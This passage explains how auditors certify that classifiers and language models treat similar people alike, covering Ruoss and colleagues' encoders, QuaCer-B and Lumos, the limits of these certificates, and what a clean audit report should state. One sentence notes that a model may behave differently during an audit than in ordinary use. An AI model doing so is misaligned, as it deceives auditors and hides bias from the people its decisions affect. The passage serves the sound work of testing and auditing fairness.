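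$$\varepsilon=\max_{x'\text{ similar to }x}\ \|g(x)-g(x')\|_\infty$$

where the distance is the largest change in any single number. The second is to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every list within ε of *g*(*x*). If it does, everyone similar to *x* gets the same decision as *x*.

A missing certificate does not prove unfairness. Suppose the encoder produces one number, which is 0.50 for a certain applicant and between 0.46 and 0.57 for everyone similar. Then ε, the largest difference from the applicant's number, is 0.07. If the classifier approves everyone above 0.40, it approves the whole range from 0.43 to 0.57, and the applicant gets a certificate. If it approves only those above 0.45, part of that range is rejected and the applicant gets no certificate, even though nobody similar scores below 0.46.

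Ruoss and colleagues used encoders with at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and a simple classifier. Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. Training the encoder to place similar people close together let them certify far more people. On census data, under a rule that allowed differences in both categories and numbers, the share of people certified rose from 47.5 to 97.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 83.3 to 81.3 per cent. On law school data, only 28.9 per cent were certified under the same rule.

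### Statistical certificates for language models

None of these proofs covers a model close to the size of a language model, which has billions of parameters and accepts any text. QuaCer-B, a method from 2024, gives a statistical guarantee instead. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, adds randomly drawn text in front of them, and checks whether the model's responses show a bias between the groups. It then calculates an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for how often they do. *Lumos* (2025) uses a programming language designed for certifying language models to write a similar certificate for counterfactual bias.

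The method shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a biased response to these prompts lies within the stated interval when the added text comes from the stated distribution. If an auditor draws 50 pieces of text and finds no biased response, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the work involved depends on the number of requests rather than the number of neurons.

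This is the same kind of calculation as the bound from 300 pairs, so it has the same limits. It doesn't cover prompts outside the set or the worst possible addition. If a program decides which responses count as biased, its mistakes carry over into the certificate.

### What a perfect certificate leaves open

Even if an auditor could prove that changing an applicant's sex never changes a hiring model's decision, the model could still discriminate through proxies or accept men and women at different rates. The model that rejects everyone with a career gap would pass, although it accepts 60 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. The proof would rule this out only if the regulator's rule counted people with and without a gap as similar. The digit classifier's certified answers stayed the same even when the digits changed, so the auditor also has to test that decisions change when they should.

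A certificate also covers only the cues in its definition, so one for names does not cover dialect, neighbourhood or college. The proof no longer applies if a developer updates the model, or if the bank raises its pass mark, because different applicants are then borderline. With language models, changing the prompt can also change the result. Adding a company's details to a hiring prompt, for example, produced racial gaps of up to 12 points. A model may also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use.

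For these reasons, Morla and colleagues say that passing their benchmark is necessary but not sufficient evidence of fairness, and warn developers not to cite a pass as clearance to deploy a model. They are most concerned about medical triage, where a falsely reassuring result could leave urgent patients waiting.

### What a clean report should state

To judge a clean result, a reader needs to know:

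- the exact model version, prompt, settings and pass mark, and the dates of the tests
- which cues the auditor changed, and how many names or wordings represented each group
- where the applications came from, and whether the auditor drew them at random
- the number of pairs and of repeated runs, the approval rate, and the flips in each direction
- the confidence interval for the gap, the margin that the auditor would have accepted, and when and why the auditor chose it
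- every comparison that the auditor made, including those left out of the summary
- the smallest planted bias that the audit detected
- for a search, the method, its budget and how many planted failures it found
- for a certificate, the exact property, the region it covers and the share of real applicants in that region

Others should also be able to check the result. Morla and colleagues published every decision from their study, so anyone can recalculate the statistics. They keep another 36 profiles private, because a developer could train a model to do well on published ones. They published a digital fingerprint of each private profile to show that nobody has replaced it since.

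An auditor who followed this list might write: "In 10,000 applications drawn at random from last year's, replacing a White name with one of 20 Black names lowered the approval rate by 1.8 points (90 per cent interval 1.2 to 2.4). This is within the 3-point margin we set before testing. We did not test dialect or neighbourhood."
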